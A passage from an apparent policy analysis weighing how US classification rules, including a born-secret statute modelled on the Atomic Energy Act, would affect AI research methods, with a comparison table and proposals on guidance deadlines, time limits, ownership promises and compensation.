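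Suppose an agency had paid for part of the research and an official classified the method under the executive order. The company would have to cancel the paper, and the Canadian and Chinese inventors would lose access to their own work. Officials could have compared the method with foreign intelligence in a separate classified memo without classifying the method itself.

Under a born-secret statute modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, the method would become secret as soon as the agents found it. By the time an engineer read the result, the agents might have copied it into dozens of other logs and sent it to an overseas data centre. The company might have broken the law before any person knew the method existed, although criminal penalties would depend on what its staff knew.

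| | Unclassified, vetted readers | Classified under the executive order | Born secret by statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may read it | The company's staff, vetted officials and anyone else the company chooses | Cleared people who need to know | Cleared people who need to know, from the moment of discovery |
| May the company publish it? | Yes | Only after officials declassify it | Only after officials declassify it |
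| May the company reassign staff? | Yes | Only cleared staff may join the project; those who leave must keep the secret | The same, including for staff who joined before anyone recognised the secret |
| Penalty for leaks | Up to a year for a federal official; up to 10 or 15 years for stealing a trade secret | Up to ten years in many cases; up to life, or in some cases death, for spying for a foreign government | Set by Congress; the nuclear law allows ten years or life, depending on intent |
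| Who can appeal | The company, in court, before an agency releases its data | Cleared holders, up to an interagency panel | Whoever Congress allows; under the nuclear rules, appeals end at the Energy Department |

The classified routes carry much heavier penalties for an official who simply leaks, but an official deciding whether to leak also considers the chance of getting caught. If the official thinks that chance is 2%, a one-year sentence means an expected week in prison and a ten-year sentence about ten. Raising the chance to 20% has the same effect as making the sentence ten times longer. Detailed access logs and small groups of readers help identify a leaker, and neither requires classification.

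The heavier penalties that come with classification may still matter for a method that a foreign intelligence service badly wants. Classification also holds government computers and rooms to stricter standards that an agency might not otherwise pay to meet.

### Terms that would limit the damage

If Congress or an agency chose a classified route anyway, provisions such as written guidance before submission could make it less harmful to companies. The company would describe its method in general terms, and the agency would have perhaps 15 working days to say what it might classify. If the agency missed the deadline, the submission would stay unclassified. The company could then decide whether to volunteer the method, or could remove details the government didn't need.

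This works less well for compulsory reports, since a company with seven days to report can't wait three weeks for advice. The agency would have to publish general guidance in advance. If public guidance would reveal too much about American intelligence, a cleared employee could read a fuller version but couldn't explain it to uncleared colleagues.

The most valuable provision would probably be a statutory promise that submitting research gives the government no ownership or control over it, and that the company's original stays unclassified. Officials could still classify their own analysis. The AI Incident Reporting Act preserves trade-secret protection after submission but has no similar provision on classification. An agreement with an agency could include a similar promise, but a statute would bind every agency and outlast a change of president.

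A company's legal protection can depend on whether the government explicitly promised confidentiality. Monsanto, a chemical company, gave pesticide data to the Environmental Protection Agency over many years, and for part of that time a statute promised to keep designated trade secrets confidential. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that breaking this promise could amount to taking the company's property, for which the government would have to pay. Monsanto had no comparable claim for data submitted when no such promise applied, and the Trade Secrets Act did not create one.

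Time limits should reflect how quickly AI methods go out of date. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, the field cuts the compute needed for a given result by 30% in about four months and by 50% in eight. A method could stay useful for longer, since a developer can often combine it with later improvements. Still, an initial limit of six or twelve months seems more sensible than the executive order's default of ten years. A senior official could renew the limit by giving specific written reasons.

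Compensation is harder to design. Inventors under patent secrecy orders can already claim it, but they have to prove what they lost. A statute could instead use a formula based on the compute the company would have saved. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on training, and classification prevents it from using a method that would cut the bill by 30%. It would be owed $300 million a year, or 30 times CAISI's current budget. Congress would therefore need to create a separate fund, but then classifying the method would cost the agency nothing. Making the agency pay a small share from its own budget would give it a reason to release the method once secrecy was no longer useful.
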